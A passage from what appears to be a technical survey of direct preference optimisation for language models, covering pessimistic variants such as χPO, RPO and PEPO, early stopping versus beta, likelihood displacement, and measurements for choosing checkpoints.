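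Raising the best response's probability to 93% would add about 1.7 to the chi-squared penalty but less than 0.5 to the reward. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the optimum under χPO's penalty gives that response a probability of only about 12%. DPO failed in the same test for a different reason, because the data contained too little information about the two rare responses and DPO sometimes overestimated them.

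The assumption fails in the summarisation experiment too. The TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023, so Pythia can't have written the summaries. χPO's good results don't follow from the theorem, but they suggest that the method can tolerate some mismatch, perhaps because the reference had been fine-tuned on similar summaries. A developer can satisfy the assumption by sampling new responses from the reference and collecting judgements on them, which costs more than using an existing dataset.

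The labels may also break the assumptions. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports only 59 to 68% agreement between UltraFeedback's labels and human judgements. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to corrupted labels and to labels altered for privacy, but keeps χPO's basic approach.

### Adding a supervised term

Pessimism doesn't have to come from the divergence. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a contest between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward function:

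$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r) \Big\}.$$

The adversary tries to assign the policy a low reward, but the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$, penalises it for contradicting the preference data. Where the data provide little information about the reward, the adversary can assign a low one with almost no penalty, so the policy gains nothing by moving there. The formula subtracts the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

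If one may swap the maximum and the minimum, the contest reduces to the DPO loss plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Liu and colleagues call this regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the chosen responses as the baseline. In the three-response example with a single judgement, the added term separates the two policies with the same DPO loss, because $-\log \pi_\theta$ is 0.11 when the chosen response has probability 90% and 2.3 when it has probability 10%. But the term doesn't limit the log-ratio gap, since training can still lower the rejected response's probability indefinitely.

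RPO's guarantee depends on single-policy coverage, measured against whatever distribution produced the data. The data must also cover the baseline well, which they do when the chosen responses serve as the baseline. Barla and colleagues object that this amounts to knowing the data distribution. The objection seems weaker against RPO than against χPO, since RPO's extra term requires only samples from the baseline, which the dataset contains.

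Huang and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex, or nearly so, meaning that it contains a suitable compromise between any two of its members. Neural networks with fixed architectures don't guarantee this. The four-response example allowed only two reward functions, one favouring $y_1$ and the other $y_2$. When neither response appears in the data, the corresponding policies give equal probability to every response that does appear, so the supervised term can't separate them, and RPO may choose the wrong one just as DPO does. A convex set would also contain the average of the two functions. At a beta of 0.05, the policy for that average gives $y_0$ a probability of about 98%, and the adversary would choose it. It is unknown how closely a large language model resembles the convex case.

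The measured gains from RPO are small. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model on a smaller mixture of datasets, both with about 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO won 56% of comparisons against DPO for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model, but with 150 prompts each, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
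|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 21.15 | 7.28 |
| Mistral | RPO | 23.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma | DPO | 15.36 | 7.69 |
| Gemma | RPO | 15.51 | 7.92 |

The probability of the chosen responses stayed notably higher with RPO, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence of less overoptimisation. This is weak evidence, because Rafailov and colleagues saw win rates improve while that probability was falling.

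### PEPO

Barla and colleagues estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models instead of distance from the reference. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains a separate policy on each. To save memory, the policies share one frozen base model and differ only in their low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Each policy uses a DPO loss with a small shift that makes its implicit rewards more conservative. To generate text, PEPO puts the policies' probabilities for each response on a common scale, takes the lowest as the response's score, and rescales the scores to sum to 1.

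Suppose three members give an unfamiliar response probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.02, a good response 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, and a third response the rest. The lowest values for the three responses are 0.01, 0.30 and 0.10. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the unfamiliar response has a probability of 2%, whereas averaging the members would have given it 21%. An error that only one member makes therefore has little effect, but an error they all share remains, and shared errors could easily occur because the members start from the same model.

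PEPO has a single-policy guarantee that doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses. The proof covers only the tabular case, in which prompts and responses are finite in number and each probability can vary freely. With $|\mathcal{X}|$ prompts, $|\mathcal{A}|$ responses and $N$ comparisons, the error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\, e^{R}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

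where $C^\pi$ now measures coverage by the actual data. The square of the number of possible responses makes the bound meaningless for language. The theorem also requires $L$ to be at least $3.5 \log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta)$, which is 19 members for a single prompt with three responses at 95% confidence. The experiments with language models worked best with two or three.

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply on every base model in this test, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not its best. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, with $L = 3$ members for Llama-3.1-8B and $L = 2$ for two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral. Adding more members made the results worse for Zephyr and Mistral because each member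 had less data. The table compares the methods at their best epochs.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads by several standard errors, and Barla and colleagues report that it also performed well with the 34-billion-parameter Yi model. But these results compare peak performance, and an ensemble may outperform a single model for reasons unrelated to overoptimisation. The training curves may also be flat partly because PEPO's members have trained less. If the batch size is the same, each member takes only $1/L$ as many steps per epoch as DPO, which could delay any decline.

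Training takes no more computation than DPO, since the members together process each pair once per epoch, and they can train in parallel. The extra computation comes when the model generates text. The method that matches the theory draws a complete response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest score divided by that member's own probability. In the example above, this accepts 41% of drafts, so PEPO writes an average of 2.4 drafts per answer. Generation takes longer the more the members disagree. For the large experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore applied the minimum token by token, which is faster but not covered by the theorem. In their test with Llama, drawing complete responses gave the highest win rate, DPO was the fastest, and the token-level version offered the best compromise between win rate and speed.

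PEPO also leaves a developer with a rule for combining several policies instead of a single trained model, so they can't save the result as an ordinary checkpoint and continue training from it. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend PEPO only as the last step of a training pipeline.

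## How does DPO change with more training, and is stopping early the same as raising beta?

A DPO policy starts at the reference model and moves away from it during training, so a developer can keep the policy close to the reference by stopping early. A larger beta usually keeps it closer too. The two controls are nearly interchangeable when there is a single preference pair, but not when there are many.

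### The time course of one pair

Take one pair with one judgement, and suppose that training can change its gap $h$ directly rather than through the parameters of a network. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, the gap grows at a rate equal to the size of its gradient:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

Here $t$ is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For the margin $m = \beta h$, this becomes $dm/dt = \beta^2/(1 + e^m)$. Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^m$ and integrating from $m = 0$ at $t = 0$ gives

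$$m + e^m = 1 + \beta^2 t.$$

While the margin is small, $e^m$ is close to $1 + m$, so the gap is about $\beta t/2$. Once the margin is large, $e^m$ dominates and the gap is about $(1/\beta)\log(\beta^2 t)$. A larger beta therefore makes the gap grow faster early in training and more slowly later.

| Training time $t$ | Gap at beta 0.1 | Gap at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
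| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |

The two curves cross at a training time of about 190, when both gaps are 7.6 nats. Neither curve ever levels off. Late in training, tripling the training time adds $(\log 3)/\beta$ to the gap, or 11 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 2.2 nats at 0.5.

For any fixed training time, one value of beta gives the widest gap. Setting the derivative of $h$ with respect to beta to zero gives a margin of exactly 2 and a beta of about $2.9/\sqrt{t}$, which is 0.092 at $t = 1{,}000$. Lowering beta to 0.01 would cut the gap from 22 nats to 5, because the run would end before the pair had moved far. Kruzhilov's tolerance model has a similar peak.

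If only the gap matters, stopping early can replace a larger beta. A run with beta at 0.1 reaches a gap of 11 nats at $t = 310$, and stopping it there would then give the same result as running to $t = 1{,}000$ with beta at 0.5.

### Learning rates and adaptive optimisers

When the learning rate changes during a run, $t$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Doubling the learning rate then has the same effect as doubling the number of steps, provided each step stays small. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not equivalent to a run planned at half the length with the same peak rate. The checkpoint has covered 75% of the full run's $t$, while the shorter run covers only 50% by its end.

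Most DPO runs use adaptive optimisers such as Adam or RMSProp. These rescale each update, which cancels the factor of beta that all the gradients share, so a larger beta loses most of its early speed advantage. With only one pair, the shrinking weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ would largely cancel too, and the gap would keep growing at a steady rate instead of slowing down. In a batch of many pairs, the optimiser can't rescale each pair separately, so pairs that the policy already separates well still contribute less to the update. Beta then mainly determines how wide a gap must be before its pair stops contributing much.

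### Early stopping as a penalty

In linear regression, early stopping and a penalty on large coefficients give similar results. Ridge regression adds $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss. Along an independent direction in the data where the inputs have variance $s$, gradient flow from zero reaches a fraction $1 - e^{-st}$ of the unpenalised solution after time $t$, while ridge regression gives a fraction $s/(s + \lambda)$. If $\lambda = 1/t$, both fractions are close to $st$ when $st$ is small and close to 1 when it is large, so both methods suppress low-variance directions and fit high-variance ones almost fully. The fractions differ moderately in between. At $st = 1$, gradient flow reaches 63% of the unpenalised solution and ridge regression gives 50%.

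Gao and colleagues found something similar in RLHF. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the true reward exactly, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against smaller proxy reward models. When they varied the weight of the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the true reward level off sooner. They describe this effect as akin to early stopping, and warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, which widened the gap between them.

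If DPO behaved the same way, a run stopped early at a small beta would have the same win rate as a completed run at a large beta whenever their KL divergences matched. Rafailov and colleagues fitted curves of the same form to final and intermediate checkpoints. This is consistent with that prediction, but runs with different betas could still lie on different curves of that form.

### Where the equivalence breaks

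When each pair has only one judgement, DPO has no finite solution, so the gap between the preferred and rejected responses keeps growing until training is stopped. Ridge regression differs because it has a finite solution for every positive $\lambda$, and a run that reaches that solution stays there.

When annotators disagree, the gap does settle. If a share $p$ prefers the chosen response, the flow becomes

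$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \beta\,\big(p - \sigma(\beta h)\big),$$

and the gap approaches its finite optimum. Early in the run, however, it grows in proportion to $p - \frac{1}{2}$. A unanimous pair is then only 25% ahead of a pair with 90% agreement, although its final gap would be infinite. Early stopping therefore compresses the differences between strong preferences. This loses information if the shares are accurate, but it is useful protection if a pair is unanimous only because a single person judged it.

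Stopping early and raising beta also differ in how they affect pairs that the model learns at different speeds. If a pair's gap responds $c$ times as fast to training, perhaps because many similar pairs push the parameters in the same direction, its time course is $m + e^m = 1 + c\beta^2 t$. Suppose one pair learns ten times as fast as another, and training continues until the fast pair has a gap of 11 nats. The slow pair has then reached 6.3 nats if beta is 0.5, but only 1.5 if beta is 0.1. Stopping early at a small beta therefore favours whatever the model learns quickly, while training longer at a large beta makes the gaps more even. Which is better depends on the data. If the slow pairs are mostly mislabelled, it helps to stop before the policy fits them. If the policy learns to write longer answers from the fast pairs and to be accurate from the slow ones, stopping early means it learns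 mostly to write longer answers.

Stopping early and raising beta also differ in how they affect responses outside the preference data. Beta acts only on the gaps between judged responses, while stopping early limits how far the parameters move, and therefore how much any response can change, judged or not. This limit may still be too loose to be useful, because a few large steps can change a model a great deal.

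### Likelihood displacement

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses can widen whether the probability of the chosen response rises or falls. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The researchers call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

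They first studied it in a very simple setting. They fine-tuned three models to answer in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt, with beta at 0.1 and a preference between two single tokens. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" at one stage fell from 99% to 3%. This was benign because the probability went to other forms of the same word, such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and part of the lost probability went to "Yes".

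In the OLMo runs, stopping early at step 5 would have kept the model at its worst. By then, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average and was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight stable runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer in the top three, and one form of "no" had gained 90 points.

Razin and colleagues report the largest drop between any two steps of a run, which can exaggerate the final damage. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell by 59 percentage points at one stage, but after 100 steps it was 86 points above its starting value.

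Their explanation also uses gradient flow. A model represents each output token $z$ by a vector $W_z$, and a preference between single tokens changes the log-probability of every other token in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle,$$

apart from a term that is the same for all tokens. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels in the difference. The direction from "Never" to "No" may then have little to do with refusal, and "Yes" can lie along it.

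For full responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses. They tested it by training three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The more similar the two responses in each pair were, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell in all three models. On the least similar pairs, it rose. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the falls.

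In the most worrying result, training a model to prefer refusals made it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from a chat model to each of several hundred unsafe prompts, then trained the model to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the preference was between two good answers. After one epoch, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48 and 59 nats respectively.

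One epoch was only 12 updates, with about 370 training prompts in batches of 32. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the training loss still fell, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which was fifty times the rate in the single-prompt runs. The damage therefore came from a dozen large steps, and smaller steps might have done less.

They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. The log-probability of the chosen responses still fell, by 28 nats for Llama and 46 for Gemma, so that fall did not by itself lower the refusal rate. Shorter training may explain part of the improvement, since the remaining pairs, about 18, fit into a single batch. But less training alone would not explain why refusals became more common than before DPO. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, though it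 raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way the chosen response can lose probability. It comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of token $i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ against a rejected token lowers its score by $\eta(1 - \pi_{\text{rejected}})$ and raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta\pi_i$, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

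The table follows one such step with $\eta = 1$, for four tokens with initial probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%.

| Token | Before | After rejecting the 1% token | After rejecting the 70% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

When the step pushes down token D, D has only one percentage point to lose, yet A gains ten, mostly from B and C. If the chosen response contains B, that response loses probability without being pushed down directly. When the step pushes down A instead, all the other tokens gain. DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which offsets some of the loss. But DPO's weight on a pair depends on the gap and not on how unlikely the rejected response has become, so DPO keeps pushing that response down long after it is too rare to matter.

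To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Over eight epochs of DPO, the gap between chosen and rejected responses kept widening, while the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. But the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63. The model was putting more probability on its top-ranked token, whether or not that token was a good choice. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why over-trained models repeat phrases.

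The same reasoning suggests a counterintuitive remedy. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO began to lower their probability. They then gave this model and one fine-tuned in the usual way the same DPO training. The table shows the win rate, in per cent, of the model fine-tuned on both kinds of response against the usual one.

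| DPO epochs | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The altered model was slightly worse before DPO and better after it. Its advantage was largest at four epochs according to both judges, although their estimates of its size differed. Each comparison is between two models with the same amount of training, so the figures don't show when either model was at its best.

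Later work examines the optimiser and the choice of pairs as possible causes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that updates against rejected responses grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. It proposes an optimiser that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which reduces movement in those directions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, attributes the problem to easy pairs, in which the rejected response is already unlikely but still produces a large and noisy gradient.

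The similarity of the two responses can cause harm even when neither is unlikely. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled both responses from the model itself, and the model still degraded. Sampling this way should have largely prevented the problem if unlikely rejected responses were its only cause.

### How much of a fall is too much?

Win rates can rise while the chosen responses become less likely, so a developer who stopped training when their likelihood first fell would often stop too soon. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which this fall becomes harmful. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a larger private dataset. For each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, they tried six values of the main coefficient and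 trained for up to one epoch. They then used a separate reward model to compare the outputs with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models on 433 prompts.

Shi and colleagues found the best win probabilities at intermediate likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, rather than where the gap between them was widest. With DPO and IPO, the runs with the widest gaps began to lose quality after about 1,000 steps, or roughly half an epoch of UltraFeedback. This is later than the quarter of an epoch that Rafailov and colleagues found for small betas, but the two studies used different models, batch sizes and learning rates. Shi and colleagues used peak learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$, which are high for DPO.

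A modest fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses seems to help because it makes the outputs more varied. Shi and colleagues found that models that gave these responses a lower likelihood produced more distinct phrases across their outputs, and early in training this went with a higher win probability. But models that kept the chosen responses more likely were better at factual recall, scoring higher on two sets of trivia questions. The right moment to stop therefore depends on whether the developer wants better conversation or better recall. Shi and colleagues also propose stopping when the entropy of the model's next-token predictions starts to fall.

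DPO still needs tuning when a supervised term is added to keep up the likelihood of the chosen responses. In Shi and colleagues' DPO runs, the term had little effect on the win probability when it barely changed that likelihood, but it could also raise the likelihood too far.

### Epochs, learning rates and the amount of data

Shi and colleagues trained within a single epoch because recent studies had done so, and most of the DPO experiments described so far did the same. This is sensible because every pair is new to the policy during the first epoch, so the loss on each batch is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen pairs. In later epochs, the policy may have memorised the labels. Repetition also moves the policy further without adding information. Gao and colleagues found that training reward models for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the policy's eventual true reward,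 while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially.

Memorising the labels doesn't always make the outputs worse, however. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that the chat model of that name overfitted strongly after one epoch of DPO, reaching perfect accuracy on the training pairs. Its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval did not fall, and the best model had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of DPO. Barla and colleagues' DPO runs also improved for a few epochs before they got much worse.

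The time course suggests why extra epochs can be harmless. At Zephyr's beta of 0.1, the late formula implies that going from one epoch to three adds 11 nats to a pair's gap, about half the gap a typical pair might already have. At a beta of 0.01, the same extra training would add 110 nats. Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs fit this pattern, since cutting beta tenfold hurt DPO far more than training for three extra epochs.

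The length of supervised fine-tuning before DPO also matters. When the Zephyr team fine-tuned for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. Ren and Sutherland found that the probabilities of both responses fell more during DPO after longer fine-tuning. Their account of squeezing predicts this, because fine-tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and in a more concentrated distribution, pushing down an unlikely token raises the probability of the most likely token more.

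Epochs are a poor unit for comparing recipes because their length depends on the dataset and their effect depends on the learning rate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, describes a sweep of DPO learning rates from $8 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, in which $2 \times 10^{-6}$ worked best. The models needed much higher rates than the institute's earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used rates of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$, tuned together with a beta of 5 or 10. At an equal number of steps, this 20- to 40-fold difference in learning rate outweighs the difference between one epoch and three.

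Some studies now vary the learning rate and the length of training together. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines three learning rates with either 52 or 104 updates on HelpSteer2, a small preference dataset, so total training time (learning rate times updates) varies about tenfold. Such a grid can show whether a method works only at one training length.

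*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, treats the amount of data as a separate control. Some of its preference pairs use a stronger model's response as the chosen one and a weaker model's as the rejected one, so new pairs are easy to produce. Performance peaked at different amounts of data for different kinds of task, and training beyond the peak made it worse. The decline came as the dataset grew, so repeated pairs can't easily explain it. The extra training steps are a more likely cause.

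The Olmo 3 developers therefore swept the learning rate and dataset size to control the total amount of optimisation, and chose the setting that scored best on their development benchmarks. One advantage of using a smaller dataset over stopping a long run early is that the learning rate can finish decaying. But the developers had to choose one dataset size for all tasks, so the model will have trained too long for some and not long enough for others.

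*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) fixes training at 1,000 steps with 128 pairs each and searches over beta and the learning rate. It selects the final settings by average performance on a separate set of benchmarks. With the number of steps fixed, the learning rate serves much of the purpose of early stopping, and searching it together with beta avoids assuming that one can substitute for the other.

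## Which measurement should decide which checkpoint to keep?

To decide when to stop training or which saved checkpoint to keep, a developer needs a measurement that tracks the quality of the model's answers. The simplest measurements use preference pairs the developer already has. Others require generating new answers from the model, and the most direct ones also require a judge to evaluate those answers.

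### Validation loss and preference accuracy

Validation loss is the DPO loss on pairs held out from training. Preference accuracy is the share of those pairs for which the gap $h$ is positive, meaning the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Both require only the log-probabilities of existing responses, so they take very little compute.

Neither accuracy nor loss predicts quality well. In their summarisation runs, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, neither accuracy nor loss predicted the win rate. This same-size comparison is the one that matters, because a developer chooses among checkpoints of one model.

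In DPO runs by Barla and colleagues, higher validation losses were associated with better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best.

Validation loss can rise without any drop in accuracy. Suppose a policy ranks 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, and every margin has a size of 1. The validation loss is 0.56. If further training triples every margin without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 75% but the loss rises to 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained policy. This happens because the loss on a wrongly ranked pair grows roughly in line with its margin, while the loss on a correctly ranked pair has little room to fall. In *Don't stop me now*, a study of checkpoint selection, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) cite a similar effect in ordinary classifiers, where a few examples with extremely large losses can raise the average while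 accuracy holds steady or improves.

The gap with the lowest loss is inversely proportional to beta, so beta also affects where the validation loss reaches its minimum, regardless of the quality of the answers. Even for a fixed policy, the validation loss depends on beta. With gaps of 10 nats, the policy above has a loss of 0.56 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.80 at a beta of 0.3, so validation losses can't be meaningfully compared between runs with different betas. Accuracy can be compared because it depends only on the sign of $h$, but that also means it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved.

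Both measurements also score fixed responses, while quality depends on what the model generates. According to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), DPO lacks a property called win rate-correspondence, so a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. The loss can even fall while neither the win rate nor the divergence from the reference improves. The paper suggests that this is why it can help to stop DPO after one epoch, far from any sign of overfitting, or to choose checkpoints by win rate.

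Rafailov and colleagues say that loss is a better guide to performance in pretraining and instruction tuning than in DPO. The difference may be a matter of degree, because *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that validation loss can also diverge from the quality of generated text in supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers still select checkpoints by accuracy. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which estimates how much each preference dataset contributes to a model, keeps the checkpoint with the largest share of positive length-normalised gaps on held-out pairs. It uses the average gap only as a late tie-breaker. In its sequential runs, the selected checkpoint becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next dataset, so a poor choice affects every later stage. Accuracy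 remains useful for detecting a run that has learned nothing, but it is much less useful for deciding when to stop training.

### Entropy and the most likely tokens

Shi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the model's next-token predictions. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely tokens and their total probability. Neither measurement requires a judge, and a language model computes the necessary probabilities whenever it processes text.

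In their DPO and IPO runs, the entropy first rose and then fell, often turning at about the same time as the win probability. They explain this by looking at the tokens of the chosen responses, which are usually the most likely ones at first. As these tokens lose probability, others catch up and the entropy rises. Once the others have overtaken them, probability concentrates on the new most likely tokens and the entropy falls. With only two possible tokens, for example, the entropy is 0.47 bits when the chosen response's token has a probability of 90%, 1 bit at 50%, and 0.47 bits again at 10%.

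Runs with the hinge loss deteriorated differently. The entropy of the top ten tokens kept rising, but their total probability fell, so the model more often drew a token from outside the top ten. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer. A developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed this deterioration. In the DPO runs, diversity measured by counting distinct phrases across outputs kept rising after the entropy had begun to fall, so that measure would not have revealed the problem there.

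Shi and colleagues propose stopping once the entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't test this rule or give the threshold a value. As the two-token example shows, the same entropy can occur before and after the peak. A fixed threshold might therefore stop a run at its first step, so a drop from the highest value so far seems a safer trigger. The right entropy also depends on the task. As Shi and colleagues point out, a model asked for a random number between 0 and 10 should spread its probability widely.

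### KL on the model's own samples

The basic estimate of the reverse KL is the average of $\log u$ over responses sampled from the policy. Single values can be negative, although the true KL never is. A usually less noisy estimate takes one sampled response $y_i$ for each of $n$ prompts and compares the two models' complete next-token predictions at every position $t$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big).$$

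Both have the true KL as their expected value, but the second removes the noise from randomly drawing a token at each position. The samples must come from the policy's unmodified probabilities, because sampling at a low temperature or always taking the most likely token estimates a different quantity.

To enforce a KL budget, a developer could save a checkpoint every 100 steps, sample 200 responses from each and keep the last checkpoint within the budget. If $\log u$ has a standard deviation of 15 nats between responses, the basic estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 nats, which is accurate enough for a budget of 18 nats. The developer has to generate text but doesn't need a judge.

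The KL budget is harder to interpret when answers change length, because the KL of a response adds up over its tokens. If answers become 75% longer while the KL per token stays the same, a KL of 10 nats grows to 17.5. A developer can also track the KL per token to see whether the total changed because of length, KL per token, or both.

Developers also can't judge a checkpoint's quality from its KL distance until someone has measured the distance at which quality peaks. A KL budget is therefore most useful for repeating a recipe whose win rates the developer has already measured at several distances. The same budget may not suit another model, because smaller models tended to overoptimise sooner in Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

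### Win rates from saved checkpoints

DPO's training steps generate no text, but a developer can still monitor the win rate during training by saving a checkpoint, sampling answers from it and having a judge compare them. This can be done during a pause or on another machine while training continues. Barla and colleagues, by contrast, argue that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor the win rate during training.

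After every epoch, Barla and colleagues generated answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge them. For an 8-billion-parameter model using PEPO's token-level generation, this took about 30 minutes on their fastest GPU. An epoch of training took 3.61 hours without the ensemble, so a 30-minute evaluation after each epoch adds about 14% to the time. The same evaluation took 1.25 hours on an older GPU. Evaluating an ordinary DPO model should take less time.

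Shi and colleagues tested much more often, calculating win probabilities every 50 steps, or at about 39 checkpoints in one epoch of UltraFeedback. Monitoring quality during training is therefore possible, and the practical obstacles are the resources it requires and the reliability of the judge.

A reward model costs less to run as a judge than a large language model, and it can give graded scores. Shi and colleagues used the function $\sigma$ to turn the difference between two answers' rewards into a win probability. Graded scores usually vary less from prompt to prompt than plain wins and losses. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 180 prompts give the same precision as 500.

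Checkpoints should be compared using a different judge from the one that labelled the training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) shows the danger in online DPO, where the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels them. When the judge was a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, policies often reached win rates above 90% while their accuracy on benchmarks dropped by more than 10%. With a stronger reward model, win rates stayed around 50 to 60%. The paper recommends testing general capabilities alongside preferences. Training directly against the weak judge gave those policies far more opportunity to exploit its flaws than choosing among a dozen checkpoints would. Still, a capability test takes little extra work and can expose a collapse that the judge rewards.

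### Stopping with patience or choosing afterwards

A patience rule ends training when a measurement has not improved for a set number of checks, then keeps the best checkpoint so far. The alternative is to complete the planned run and choose among all saved checkpoints.

Apicella and colleagues compared the two on classifiers rather than language models. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets. They set the patience to 20 epochs. For each run, they measured how far the selected checkpoint fell below the best test result at any epoch. The table shows the shortfall that only the worst 5% of runs exceeded, as a percentage of the best result, for tabular networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy that give more weight to rare classes.

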